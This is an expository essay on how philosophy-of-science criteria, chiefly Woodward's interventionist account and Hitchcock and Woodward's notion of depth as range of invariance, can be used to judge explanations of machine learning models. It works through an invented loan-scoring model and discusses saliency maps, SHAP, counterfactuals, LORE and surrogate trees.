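# What makes an explanation of a machine learning model deep and general

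## What is being explained, and what an explanation of a model looks like

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots run on very large ones. Many of these models are far too big for anyone to follow their calculations step by step, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for explaining why a model produces the outputs it does. They have many such methods, but have had much less success in determining which of the resulting explanations are good. Philosophers of science have worked on a version of that problem for decades, and some of them now apply their criteria to trained models. The two most important criteria are depth, which is roughly how fully an explanation shows what an outcome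 depends on, and scope, which is the range of systems that one explanation covers.

To rank explanations, we first need to know what they explain. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes the parts of supervised learning, the textbook case. Someone collects a dataset of inputs paired with correct answers, such as photographs of animals and the animals' names. The model has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and computes a function from inputs to predictions. An optimization procedure changes the parameters until the predictions are close to the answers in the data, and the developers then test the model on examples not used in training. The result is a function with learned parameters. Large language models are also functions of this kind, although they learn from raw text without separate answers.

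An invented loan model shows the same parts at a size that anyone can check by hand. It takes two inputs, an applicant's income and debt, both in thousands, and works like this:

score = income − 2 × debt

The model grants credit if the score is at least 20 and refuses it otherwise. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8 scores 30 − 16 = 14, so the output is a refusal. The threshold of 20 came out of training, by a second formula:

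threshold = 10 + 100 × default rate

The default rate, the share of borrowers in the training data who failed to repay, was 0.10, which gives 10 + 10 = 20. Real training is rarely this simple, but we may now need to explain the model's training history as well as its behaviour.

### Three things one may want explained

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. The refused applicant wants an explanation of one output, her refusal. The short answer is that she scored 14 and needed 20. XAI researchers call an explanation of a single prediction "local". Räz points out that a full answer to "why did this person get this prediction?" would in principle cover the entire history that led up to the prediction, but that people usually have something narrower in mind. They may want to know why the output was a refusal rather than an approval,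 or which similar applicants would have got the loan.

A regulator is more likely to ask how the model treats applicants in general. The explanandum is then the whole function, and an explanation of it is "global". For the loan model, the two lines about score and threshold are a complete answer. They also answer every local question, since anyone who has them can work out what happens to any applicant. Räz says that, for models generally, full knowledge of the function entails the answer to each question about particular cases. But nobody can take in the full function of a large network, so people are left with approximations of it or a handful of cases.

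Neither answer explains why the threshold is 20. That is a question about training, and its answer depends on the default rate. If the rate had been 0.04, the threshold would have been 14 and the same applicant would have narrowly passed. Machine learning researchers ask this kind of question about deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple units. These networks mostly do well on new examples, even though they often have so many parameters relative to training examples that one would expect them to memorize those examples and do badly on anything new. Räz (2024) found several promising proposals about why this is so, but no satisfactory answer. A related puzzle is why training finds good parameter settings so reliably, when it makes only small local improvements and could easily get stuck. For some very simple networks, there are proofs that it won't. Räz calls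 these "how-possibly" explanations, because they show how training could succeed but leave open whether it succeeds that way in the networks people use.

It is easy to confuse what someone wants explained with what the explanation may mention, and Räz asks for both to be stated. The refused applicant has no interest in the training procedure for its own sake, but it can still be relevant to her question about one output. If the default rate in the data was unusually high because the bank collected it during a recession, a good answer should mention that.

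### The model and the world

A loan model predicts whether people will repay, so someone might cite debt to explain either why the model refuses indebted applicants or why indebted people default. Suppose the borrowers with large debts in the training data defaulted because they had lost their jobs, and the debts themselves did no harm. The model would still give indebted applicants lower scores. Debt would then correctly explain why the model refuses them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that debt made the borrowers default.

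Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these two aims model audit and scientific inference, and say that XAI research often conflates them. Their example is a researcher who wants to know how language and maths skills are related among pupils in Portuguese schools. She first fits a straight line that predicts the maths grade, on a scale of 0 to 20, from the Portuguese grade. The line's slope of 0.77 has a meaning outside the model, which is that pupils who score one point higher in Portuguese tend to score about three quarters of a point higher in maths. She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the information in the dataset. The mean squared error on unseen pupils drops from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain may come from the extra inputs. But the network has nothing that corresponds to the slope, because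 a high value for one of its weights may raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the other weights.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that researchers can still learn about pupils from the network by studying it as a whole, for instance by asking how its predictions vary with the Portuguese grade among realistic pupils. They add that the result is only an association, and that researchers need further assumptions to draw conclusions about causes.

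Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, describes networks that forecast temperature and three other weather variables over the entire globe. They perform only slightly worse than a leading European forecasting model, although their makers used almost no knowledge of meteorology. Beisbart thinks that somebody who learns tomorrow's weather from such a network usually doesn't understand why it will occur. The network would have to contain an explanation of the weather, and scientists typically don't know whether it does. He grants that they can still use networks in a longer investigation to find facts that belong in an explanation. But good prediction does not guarantee that a network contains an explanation, however well one understands the network itself.

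We can ask about the depth and scope of both kinds of explanation. An explanation of a model is right or wrong depending on facts about the model, even when the model is badly wrong about the world.

### The forms explanations take

Explanations of a model can take quite different forms. A saliency map colours each pixel of an input image by how much that pixel mattered to the classification. The simplest method computes a gradient, which is how fast the score for a label such as "greyhound" would rise or fall if the pixel changed slightly. (The same calculation on the loan model's score gives 1 for income and −2 for debt.) *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes a network that labels a photograph of a dog guarding a book as a greyhound. One well-known method highlights the dog and some odd areas around the book, while another,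 Grad-CAM, highlights only the book. Nobody can say which is right, because there is no independent record of what the network relied on.

Feature-importance scores extend the idea from pixels to any input. Each input gets a number for its share in the prediction, and in widely used methods such as SHAP the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the prediction for a reference case. The split depends heavily on the reference. If the reference is someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 5, who scores 30, the refused applicant's 16-point gap splits into 10 for income and 6 for debt. If the reference is someone with an income of 30 and no debt, who also scores 30, debt accounts for all 16 points.

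A single counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. The article on the R package *counterfactuals* repeats the standard example from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018): "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan". In the invented case, changing either the income to 36 thousand or the debt to 5 thousand would have been enough, with the other unchanged. Which change is smaller depends on how one weighs a thousand of income against a thousand of debt.

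An extracted rule is an if-then statement that a method recovers from the model's behaviour. The rule "If income is at most 30 and debt is at least 6, refuse" always holds for the loan model and covers our applicant, but it does not cover many other refusals.

One can also build a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the first. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. *Single Tree Approximation* describes an early method, trepan, that models the whole logic of a neural network with one such tree, so that each path from top to bottom gives the reasons for a decision. People also read the tree for hints about the original model, on the assumption, stated in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), that inputs appearing high up and often are the important ones. A small tree for the loan model might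 refuse everyone with an income under 30 and, among the rest, grant credit to those with a debt under 5. This tree matches the model's decision on our applicant, but it would refuse someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 10, who scores 30 and gets the loan from the real model. The tree's fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the model's, is therefore imperfect.

The forms of explanation so far don't require looking inside the model, although gradient methods need access to its calculations. An account of internal mechanisms explains how the model works inside. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand, and they note that it is often compared to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Its basic units are features,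 which are interpretable properties that the network represents internally, and circuits, which are features joined by weights. In a vision network, one feature may respond to curves and feed into later ones that respond to more complicated shapes. For the loan model, the whole account would be "double the debt, subtract it from income, compare with 20". It is much harder to tell whether such a simple account correctly describes the parts of a real network. One formal test, causal abstraction, checks whether matching changes to the network and to the account have matching effects.

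These are all post-hoc explanations, which are made for a model that already exists. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) distinguish them from models that are interpretable by design, and note that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. The loan model is interpretable by design, so it needs no post-hoc explanation. That makes it a good test case, because we can compare each explanation with the formula to see what it gets right and what it leaves out, which we cannot do with the dog and the book.

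### Why philosophy of science comes into it

The machine learning literature has not settled which of these many forms count as explanations, or which are better than others. Moshkovitz and colleagues find "no consensus" on what constitutes an explanation. They examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method while 11% contained a formal definition of what explanations are supposed to achieve. These figures are rough, because the researchers used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched theirs on 88% of a sample of 25. But the gap between the figures is wide enough that it would remain even if there were many errors.

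They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Fifteen (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, though about three quarters of the respondents had found the methods at least moderately helpful. The survey is small, and people with a particular interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think explainability research can't postpone definitions the way deep learning postponed theory. In their view, deep learning had a clear signal of progress because its predictions got measurably better, and explainability research has no such signal. That seems right, at least for explanations whose only test is whether they look plausible. When an explanation serves a definite task, such as finding a bug, success at the task is some evidence of progress, but it doesn't show which of two explanations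 captures more of what the model's output depends on.

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest looking to philosophy, among other disciplines, for help with the definition. Philosophy can also help with ranking explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* covers three families of theory, which focus on mechanisms, on the factors that make a difference to an event, and on what would happen under interventions. A separate section covers proposals about what makes one causal explanation deeper or better than another. On Philip Kitcher's account, which falls outside the causal tradition, science explains by deriving many phenomena from few patterns of argument.

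Philosophy does not offer machine learning a finished theory of explanation. As Räz says, philosophers have worked on one since Carl Hempel's 1948 account, which treated explanation as derivation from laws, and they have not agreed on a replacement. But they have stated their rival criteria precisely enough for people to test them on cases and find where they fail, and those cases can include a loan model.

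## Showing what the output depends on

An explanation needs more than a valid derivation. On Hempel's account, to explain something is to derive it from laws, and a well-known counterexample involves a flagpole. Suppose the pole is 10 metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole casts a shadow 10 metres long, and its height seems to explain the length of the shadow. But someone who knows the shadow's length and the sun's angle can derive the pole's height just as validly from the same law, and hardly anyone would accept that the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

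Changing the pole and the shadow in turn shows that the shadow depends on the pole, not the other way round. If a workman cuts the pole down to 5 metres, the shadow shrinks to 5 metres as well. If he shortens the shadow by shining a lamp on the far half of it, the pole stays the same height.

A pole's height determines the length of its shadow, but in a program that calculates heights from shadows, the output depends on the shadow. Given a shadow of 10 metres and an angle of 45 degrees, the program returns a height of 10 metres. If the surveyor mistypes the shadow as 5 metres, the program returns 5 metres, however high the pole really is. So the shadow explains the program's output. Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher who applied this way of thinking to machine learning in 2022, uses the flagpole to make the same point. An explanation of a model has to follow the order of dependence in the model,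 even where that reverses the order in the world.

### Woodward's definition

Philosophers call the theory behind this diagnosis interventionism, and its best-known version is James Woodward's, from 2003. Woodward starts from an explanandum of the form "the variable Y has the value y". The explanans has two parts. One is a generalization, G, which relates changes in some variable or set of variables X to changes in Y. The other is a statement that X actually has the value x. Together they explain why Y is y if they meet three conditions:

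1. G and the statements about the values of X and Y are true, or approximately true.
2. According to G, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x.
3. At least one intervention would change X to a value at which Y would no longer be y, and G gives the correct new value of Y.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, write such explanations as short arguments. The premises are the values of the explanatory variables and an equation, Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), and the conclusion is the value of Y that follows from them. For the refused applicant in the loan example, the argument looks like this:

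income = 30 and debt = 8

output = refusal if income − 2 × debt is below 20, and approval otherwise

therefore, output = refusal

The third condition requires some change that would make a difference to the outcome. Hitchcock and Woodward call this a testing intervention, meaning one under which G predicts an outcome other than the actual one. Raising the applicant's income to 36 is a testing intervention, because her score would then be 20 and the rule predicts an approval, which is what the model would give her. Raising it to 32 isn't, because her score would be 16 and the rule still predicts a refusal. That prediction is also correct, but a rule that the model refuses everybody would make the same correct prediction.

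If an explanation didn't have to show what the output depends on, irrelevant facts would count as explanatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but he wouldn't become pregnant without them either, so the pills explain nothing. Similarly, the loan model refuses every applicant who has an income of 30, a debt of 8 and brown hair, but hair color doesn't affect its decision. Hitchcock and Woodward add that any true generalization will still hold under many irrelevant changes, such as a change in the price of tea in China, and that this doesn't make it any more explanatory.

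On the other hand, G doesn't have to be a law of nature, as it did for Hempel, and it may have exceptions. Hitchcock and Woodward's example is an equation for the height of one particular plant:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers and U stands for unknown sources of error. The equation fails if someone withholds water all summer and then pours it all on the last day of the growing season, and it may not hold for other plants. But if it roughly describes how a little more water would have changed this plant's height, it gives a minimal explanation of that height. The theory is easier to apply to machine learning because it doesn't require explanations to use laws of nature, which nobody expects to find for one bank's loan model.

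### What counts as an intervention

Woodward's conditions on an intervention are meant to ensure that any change in Y comes about through X. Suppose a gardener uses a tap to test whether water makes a plant taller. The tap has to affect how much water the plant gets, and it has to override every other source, so that rain makes no difference to the amount. It must not affect the plant's height except through the water. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a high-pressure hose, which violates this condition because it also damages the plant. Finally, the tap's setting must be unrelated to other causes of height, which it wouldn't be if the gardener always gave more water to the plants in the best soil. Scientists often deal with this last problem by choosing at random how much water each plant gets.

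These conditions also rule out reasoning backwards from effects to causes. "If the shadow had been 5 metres long, the pole would have been shorter" may sound true, because we imagine that a shorter pole caused the shorter shadow. The statement is false if it means that someone intervened on the shadow.

Intervening on a trained model is much easier than intervening on a plant. The philosophers David Watson and Luciano Floridi, who based their own framework for explaining models on Woodward's theory, list several reasons. Nothing outside the inputs can affect the output, the same input always gives the same output (apart from models that draw random numbers), and getting another prediction usually takes very little effort. To intervene on the loan applicant's debt, one enters a different number and leaves her income unchanged. One can use the definition before settling whether this makes the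 debt a cause of the output in the full sense.

Changing one input, however, may not show what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. If she pays off her debt by selling a flat that she rents out, her income, another input, falls too. Watson and Floridi discuss a more serious case, in which a model receives an applicant's postcode but not her race, which one can often guess from the postcode. Changing her race while keeping the postcode fixed has no effect on the output. To find out how the output depends on race, one has to know how race affects where people live, and one cannot learn that by querying the model.

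### A version for trained models

Buijsman restates Woodward's definition for a model b that has received an input X₁. An explanation of its output is a generalization G that matches the model on that input, within a chosen margin of error δ:

G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± δ

There must also be at least one other input, X₂, on which the model gives a different output and G still matches it:

G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± δ, where b(X₂) ≠ b(X₁)

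G can be much cruder than the model. "For applicants with an income of 30, refuse if the debt is above 5 and approve otherwise" satisfies the definition for our applicant, because it gives the model's decision both for her debt of 8 and for a debt of 4. The small decision tree from the loan example also satisfies it. The tree's mistakes about other applicants make it a worse explanation of her refusal but don't disqualify it.

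When the output is a number, the margin of error must not be too wide. Suppose we want to explain the applicant's score of 14, and allow an error of 4 points. With a debt of 4 she would have scored 22. The generalization that everybody scores 18 is within 4 points of both scores, so it meets the two conditions as written, even though it implies that debt makes no difference. Woodward's original wording excludes this generalization, because the outcome that G predicts under the intervention has to differ from the actual one. The version for models also excludes it if the margin is less than half the difference between the two outputs.

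Every explanation of this kind includes a second case, so it answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" It contrasts both the inputs and the outputs of the two cases. For example, an applicant's debt of 8 rather than 5 explains why the model refused her rather than approved her. A different contrast in the inputs, such as her income of 30 rather than 36, gives a different but equally correct answer.

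The loan model has only two outputs, so the alternative to a refusal is obvious. When a model has more outputs, someone has to choose which alternative to compare with the actual output. Watson and Floridi describe a model that reads handwritten digits and mistakes a 1 for a 7. Someone checking the model wants to know why it didn't read the digit as a 1. The absence of closed loops in the digit explains why the model didn't read it as an 8 or a 9, but not why it didn't read it as a 1.

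LIME, another popular method, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input. By default, both SHAP and LIME explain the difference between this output and the average output, and neither lets the user choose a different contrast. Watson and Floridi object that someone with an average credit score may well want to know why it isn't higher. Comparing that score with the average can't answer the question, because there is no difference to explain.

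### Counterfactuals without a rule

The definition's second case is a counterfactual, and some researchers think counterfactuals are enough by themselves. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) define an explanation as a statement that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that other values would have produced a different score with everything else unchanged. They deliberately don't require a rule that connects the two cases, because they want to help people understand and contest decisions, and get better ones in future, without having to learn how the model works.

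Buijsman objects with the example of a baseball that breaks a window. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" sounds like an explanation. "If the Earth had had a different mass, the window would not have broken" doesn't, although it can be just as true, since a heavy enough Earth would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window. He thinks the statement about speed is illuminating only because it suggests a rule, that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough. Most people have no such rule in mind for the Earth's mass, but the second statement makes sense too once someone supplies Newton's laws.

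People can also infer the wrong rule. If the bank tells our applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 36, she may conclude that the bank requires an income of 36. But the bank refuses someone with an income of 36 and a debt of 10, who scores 16, and lends to someone with an income of only 30 and a debt of 5.

A single counterfactual can leave out much of what a model's output depends on, as an experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest change that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under one measure of the size of a change, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, far above any in the data, and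 an exam score of 20.6. When they adjusted the measure for how much each quantity varies among students, the student would have needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. A student who receives only one of these answers learns very little about how the network weighs grades against exam scores.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because counterfactuals reveal only some of the things a decision depends on. They therefore suggest offering several different counterfactuals. That should help, mostly by giving people more examples from which to work out the rule.

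Wachter and colleagues note a further problem with images. The methods for finding counterfactuals are largely the same as those for finding adversarial perturbations, which are changes that people can barely see but that make a network give the image a completely different label. Such a change fits their definition of an explanation, though it explains nothing to a person looking at the image. They respond that the altered image should be realistic. Buijsman replies that realistic cases can be just as puzzling, and cites a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel, which a network labels "banana". The network labels the same photograph correctly if the shovel is red or blue, but we still need to know how yellow affects this network's labels more generally.

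Buijsman is right about what is missing, but a counterfactual is closer to a rule than his verdict suggests. We can rewrite the bank's counterfactual as a two-line table: "income 30 and debt 8, refuse; income 36 and debt 8, approve". The table matches the model on the actual input and on one input with a different output, so it passes Buijsman's test. He accepts that G could be just a list of inputs and outputs, but says that this makes the explanation poor. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest a stricter requirement, that G should hold for all testing interventions within some neighbourhood of the actual values. A formula that is right only at a few isolated points then doesn't qualify. This excludes the two-line table, provided the neighbourhood includes a range of applicants whom the model approves.

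### Rules without a contrast

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) defines an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs. The rule's faithfulness depends on how often its predictions are wrong. The paper's first example is the rule that a robin classifier gives a positive output if and only if the image shows a robin.

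Buijsman objects that the rule describes what the network does but not why. If a child asks why a bird is a robin, people say that it has a red breast rather than list all the robins ever seen. That answer also tells the child what would make it some other bird. Buijsman concludes that the rule covers no counterfactual cases.

That conclusion seems too harsh. Because the rule contains "if and only if", it also predicts that the output would change if the image showed a sparrow, which is usually correct for a good network. The rule is weak because "robin" doesn't specify which properties of the image the network responds to. If "robin images" meant the images that the network accepts, the rule would be true by definition. Fong and Vedaldi themselves say the rule is not very insightful to anyone who already knows that the network was trained to recognize robins.

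The complaint better fits another of their examples, a network that gives the same output when an image is rotated. The loan model has a similar property, since adding 2 to an applicant's income and 1 to her debt never changes her score. Both rules can be true without exception, but neither ever predicts a different output, so there is no testing intervention. Our applicant would not learn from the second rule what would have got her the loan.

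### Saliency maps

Fong and Vedaldi also show how close a saliency map comes to being a rule. Together with the current output, the gradient behind a simple map gives an estimate for nearby inputs. For our applicant, who scores 14, the estimate is:

score = 14 + change in income − 2 × change in debt

If we add the threshold of 20, this is a good generalization with many testing interventions. It is always right for the loan model, and may be roughly right for small changes in a large network. But a saliency map leaves most of this out. It shows how strongly each input influences the output, but not the current score, the threshold or any input that would receive a different label. A map of the loan decision would colour debt twice as strongly as income. If it showed only strength, the applicant couldn't tell whether more debt would help or hurt her. Buijsman therefore says that saliency maps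 show which inputs are relevant, but not how they lead to the output.

Fong and Vedaldi criticize gradients for a different reason. In a model like the loan model, the gradient is the same for every applicant, so people who got the loan receive the same map as people who didn't. Their method looks for the smallest region of an image that, when blurred, makes the network's score for the label drop sharply. This is an intervention on the image, and it can expose mistakes. In a photograph of a truck, an earlier method had highlighted the rear bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi perturbed that area, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper can't have been what made the network recognize the truck. Their method finds a real contrast case, which the coloured map lacks. To meet Woodward's definition, the result still needs a rule specifying which properties of the region matter.

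### A rule and its counterfactuals

Decision trees pass the test almost automatically, because the branches that an input does not follow show what would have happened otherwise. A set of extracted rules can also pass if some of the rules lead to a different output. LORE, which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, may also pass. It generates artificial cases similar to the one it has to explain, runs the model on each of them, and fits a small decision tree to the outputs. The user gets a rule that covers the actual case and some counterfactual rules that lead to the opposite decision.

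Buijsman thinks LORE falls just short. In his example, the rule is that the model denies a loan to a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and a counterfactual rule is that it grants the loan if the income is above 900. The user can't tell what happens at 850. No single rule covers both the actual case and the contrasting one. Our applicant would face the same gap in the loan model if she learned that it refuses people with her income and a debt of at least 6, and approves them with a debt of at most 4. She wouldn't know that she would get the loan with a debt of 5.

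This is a fair criticism of what the user sees, but it applies less well to the method. Guidotti and colleagues take the rule and the counterfactuals from the same tree, which covers every income, including 850. Their loan example also leaves no gap between the two, since the rule refuses applicants aged 25 or under and the counterfactual applies to those over 25. So LORE already has the kind of generalization Buijsman wants, and could satisfy him by showing more of the tree.

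### Is the definition too strict?

Buijsman accepts that, on his definition, saliency maps, feature-importance scores and bare counterfactuals do not explain anything. This may seem to count against the definition, since these are among the field's most popular tools. He says that the tools are no less useful as a result, and that people who ask "why this output?" have a demanding standard in mind. If a saliency map shows that a network meant to detect tanks relies on the sky, that is enough to prove that something has gone wrong, whether or not we call the map an explanation. The tools may also suggest a correct generalization to someone who knows the subject, though this is not guaranteed.

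This reply is convincing about the tools, but it makes the dispute partly about words. Wachter and colleagues want to help an applicant act, and a counterfactual she can act on does that, whatever it is called. The definition is more useful for identifying what each tool is missing, which a developer can then fix. A saliency map needs a rule and a contrast case, a bare counterfactual needs a rule, and LORE needs to show the rule it already has.

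The definition is arguably also too lenient. Watson and Floridi imagine that Alice asks why an image network labelled a picture "cat", and Bob writes out the formula for the entire network, which has a hundred layers with a million parameters in each. Alice understands the network no better than before, even though Bob's answer meets all of Woodward's conditions. It is true, it yields the label "cat", and it correctly predicts that the label would change if the picture showed a dog.

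Their alternative, the explanation game, adds requirements. Alice names the output she wants as a contrast, the level of detail she can follow and the choices she is facing. Bob fits simpler models to the network's behaviour, and Alice asks him about hypothetical inputs until she can predict the outputs herself. The players then score the explanation for accuracy (how well Bob's model matches the network), simplicity (how well Alice can predict Bob's model) and relevance (how much she can expect to gain from the choice it leads her to make). Watson and Floridi show that, if Alice is perfectly rational and some technical conditions hold, the players will almost surely arrive at explanations that they can't improve in one respect without making them worse in another. They admit that even these may not be good enough for Alice.

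Watson and Floridi argue for relevance with the example of a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. Alice is black and poor, and the bank tells her that it refused her because of her finances. This is true, and she would have got the loan if she had been wealthy. But she would also have got it if she had been white, which matters far more to her because it might give her grounds to sue. Watson and Floridi treat the two explanations as equally simple and accurate. "The bank lends only to the wealthy" and "the bank lends only to white people" are each right about three of the four combinations of race and wealth. They prefer the explanation that cites race because of what Alice could do with it.

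We don't need to settle how much the quality of an explanation should depend on its audience to judge this example. The rule "the bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy" is right about all four combinations of race and wealth, and it reveals the role of race whether or not Alice has thought of suing. The bank's own answer meets Woodward's minimum because it is right about Alice's case and one contrast case, but it is wrong about poor white applicants.

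## Depth as the range of changes an explanation survives

Several explanations of the same output can meet Woodward's conditions, but some show much more than others about what the output depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward compare them by how much one can change before their generalizations fail. The set of changes under which a generalization stays approximately true is its range of invariance, and a wider range makes the explanation deeper. Depth is therefore a matter of degree. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, points out that a generalization can be more or less invariant, whereas it either is a law of nature or isn't.

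Hooke's law, for example, gives the force with which a stretched spring pulls back. It holds for moderate stretching but fails when someone pulls hard enough to break the spring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with Newton's law of gravitation, which holds for a much wider range of masses and distances but fails where the effects of general relativity become important. These are all changes to the system being explained. Hitchcock and Woodward distinguish depth from scope, which is whether the same law also covers other systems.

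### The loan model on 800 inputs

For the loan model, we can find the range of a rule by checking every case. If income takes whole values from 20 to 59 and debt from 0 to 19, there are 800 possible inputs. Our applicant, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 8, might conclude from the bank's counterfactual that the model grants credit whenever income is at least 36. If her debt stays at 8, this rule is right for all 40 incomes. If debt also varies, it is right for only 596 of the 800 inputs, or 74.5%. An applicant with no debt needs an income of only 20, so the rule is wrong for the 16 incomes from 20 to 35. An applicant with a debt of 19 needs an income of 58, so the rule is wrong for the 22 incomes from 36 to 57.

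Even 74.5% somewhat overstates how good the income rule is. A rule that the model refuses everybody would be right on 380 inputs, although we couldn't learn from it what the refusals depend on. For our applicant, the testing interventions are the changes after which the income rule predicts an approval. The rule is right about 348 of these 480 changes, or 72.5%.

The rule "granted if income minus twice debt is at least 20" matches the model on all 800 inputs. Suppose the bank retrains the model after the default rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The threshold becomes 10 + 15 = 25, so the new model also refuses people who score from 20 to 24. The rule now matches the new model on 704 of the 800 inputs, or 88%. A rule that includes the default rate still matches on all 800, as the table shows.

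| Granted if… | Right with debt at 8 (40 inputs) | Right on all 800 inputs | Right on all 800 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| income ≥ 36 | 40 | 596 | 572 |
| income − 2 × debt ≥ 20 | 40 | 800 | 704 |
| income − 2 × debt ≥ 10 + 100 × default rate | 40 | 800 | 800 |

All three rules explain our applicant's refusal equally accurately as long as only her income changes. They differ in what else can change without making them wrong, and Hitchcock and Woodward want to capture this difference. But a list of all 800 decisions would also be right on every input, so a wide range cannot be the only thing that makes an explanation good.

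Each of the 800 inputs can represent either a change in our applicant's circumstances or a different applicant. So for a single model, the share of inputs on which a rule is right measures both the rule's fidelity and its range, as long as we check all the inputs and not just the bank's actual customers.

### Hitchcock and Woodward's seven comparisons

Most models have too many possible inputs to check them all, and scientists can't list every change to a plant or a planet either. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore describe seven ways one generalization can explain the same outcome better than another.

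The simplest is greater accuracy over the same range. Galileo's law of fall relates the height from which someone drops an object, in metres, to the time it takes to land, in seconds:

h = 4.9 × t²

An object that takes three seconds to land has fallen 4.9 × 3² = 44.1 metres. The correct value of the constant, here 4.9, varies slightly over the Earth's surface, so measuring it locally gives a better law. Similarly, the formula "income − 1.9 × debt" gives our applicant a score of 14.8, close to her actual 14, but using 2 instead of 1.9 gives a better formula. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that some may prefer to call this kind of improvement a gain in accuracy and reserve the word "depth" for gains in range.

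A generalization can also hold wherever its rival does and in further cases too. Newton's laws of motion work well at low speeds, while Einstein's special theory of relativity also works at high speeds and is slightly more accurate at low ones. Improvements in range and accuracy often come together like this. A gradient may predict how a network's score for "greyhound" responds to tiny changes in a photograph. A generalization that predicted the effects of tiny changes equally well, and also covered changes large enough for people to see, would be deeper.

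Often, however, two ranges overlap and neither contains the other. If the actual case falls within both, Hitchcock and Woodward suggest preferring the generalization that is more accurate where they overlap, or the one whose range extends on both sides of the actual values. If one generalization about our applicant held only if her income fell, and another held whether it rose or fell, it would be reasonable to prefer the second. But this advice does not settle every case. The rule "granted if debt is at most 5" is right about our applicant for any debt, as long as her income stays at 30, while the income rule is right for any income, as long as her debt stays at 8.

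The range can also be too scattered. Hitchcock and Woodward construct an artificial version of Galileo's law, which they call "Goodmanized" after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who was known for such constructions:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = a × t²

Here a is the number that was 4.9 before, and h₀ is the height from which someone actually dropped the object. At that height one of the brackets is zero, so the whole product disappears and Galileo's law remains. The same happens at h₁, h₂ and the other chosen heights, but almost everywhere else the law is wrong. We can do the same to the loan model's score for people with a debt of 8:

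score = income − 16 + (income − 30)(income − 40)(income − 50)

This is right for incomes of 30, 40 and 50, but for an income of 31 it gives a score of 186 when the real score is 15. Hitchcock and Woodward think the artificial law is no explanation at all, rather than a shallow one, because it fails their requirement that a generalization hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. A function that swings up and down enough will be right at some points by luck. Similarly, a very flexible surrogate fitted to a handful of a model's outputs can match all of them and be wrong in between.

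Some generalizations hold only if one changes a variable in the right way. The equation for the plant's height, which uses the total amount of water, fails if the gardener saves all the water for the last day. This could count as an intervention on the amount of water under which the equation fails, or as no proper intervention at all, but Hitchcock and Woodward think the choice matters little. Either way, one can improve the equation by replacing the total with a separate variable for each week of the growing season, to capture the effects of early water and long dry periods.

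Explanations of image networks can have the same weakness. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog", and someone attributes the label to the dog's head because removing the head changes the label. They could remove it by blurring that part of the picture or by painting it black, but a black rectangle adds sharp edges, which may affect the output. If the label changes when they black out the head but not when they blur it, the claim that removing the head changes the label holds for only one way of removing it. An explanation that used finer variables, such as the head's outline and the texture of the fur, might correctly predict both results.

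Hitchcock and Woodward also prefer generalizations that are less sensitive to background conditions, meaning conditions that the generalization doesn't mention. They argue that a generalization is sensitive to a background condition when it leaves out something the outcome depends on, which a less sensitive one will usually include. They therefore see no conflict with their view that a generalization gains no explanatory power from surviving an irrelevant change, such as a change in the price of tea in China.

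This leads to their last comparison, in which one generalization turns another's background condition into an explicit variable. They call it perhaps the most fundamental way of deepening an explanation. Galileo's law takes the Earth for granted, so it fails on Mars. Newton's laws make the planet's mass and radius explicit. For heights that are small compared with the radius, they imply:

h = ½ × (gravitational constant × mass ÷ radius²) × t²

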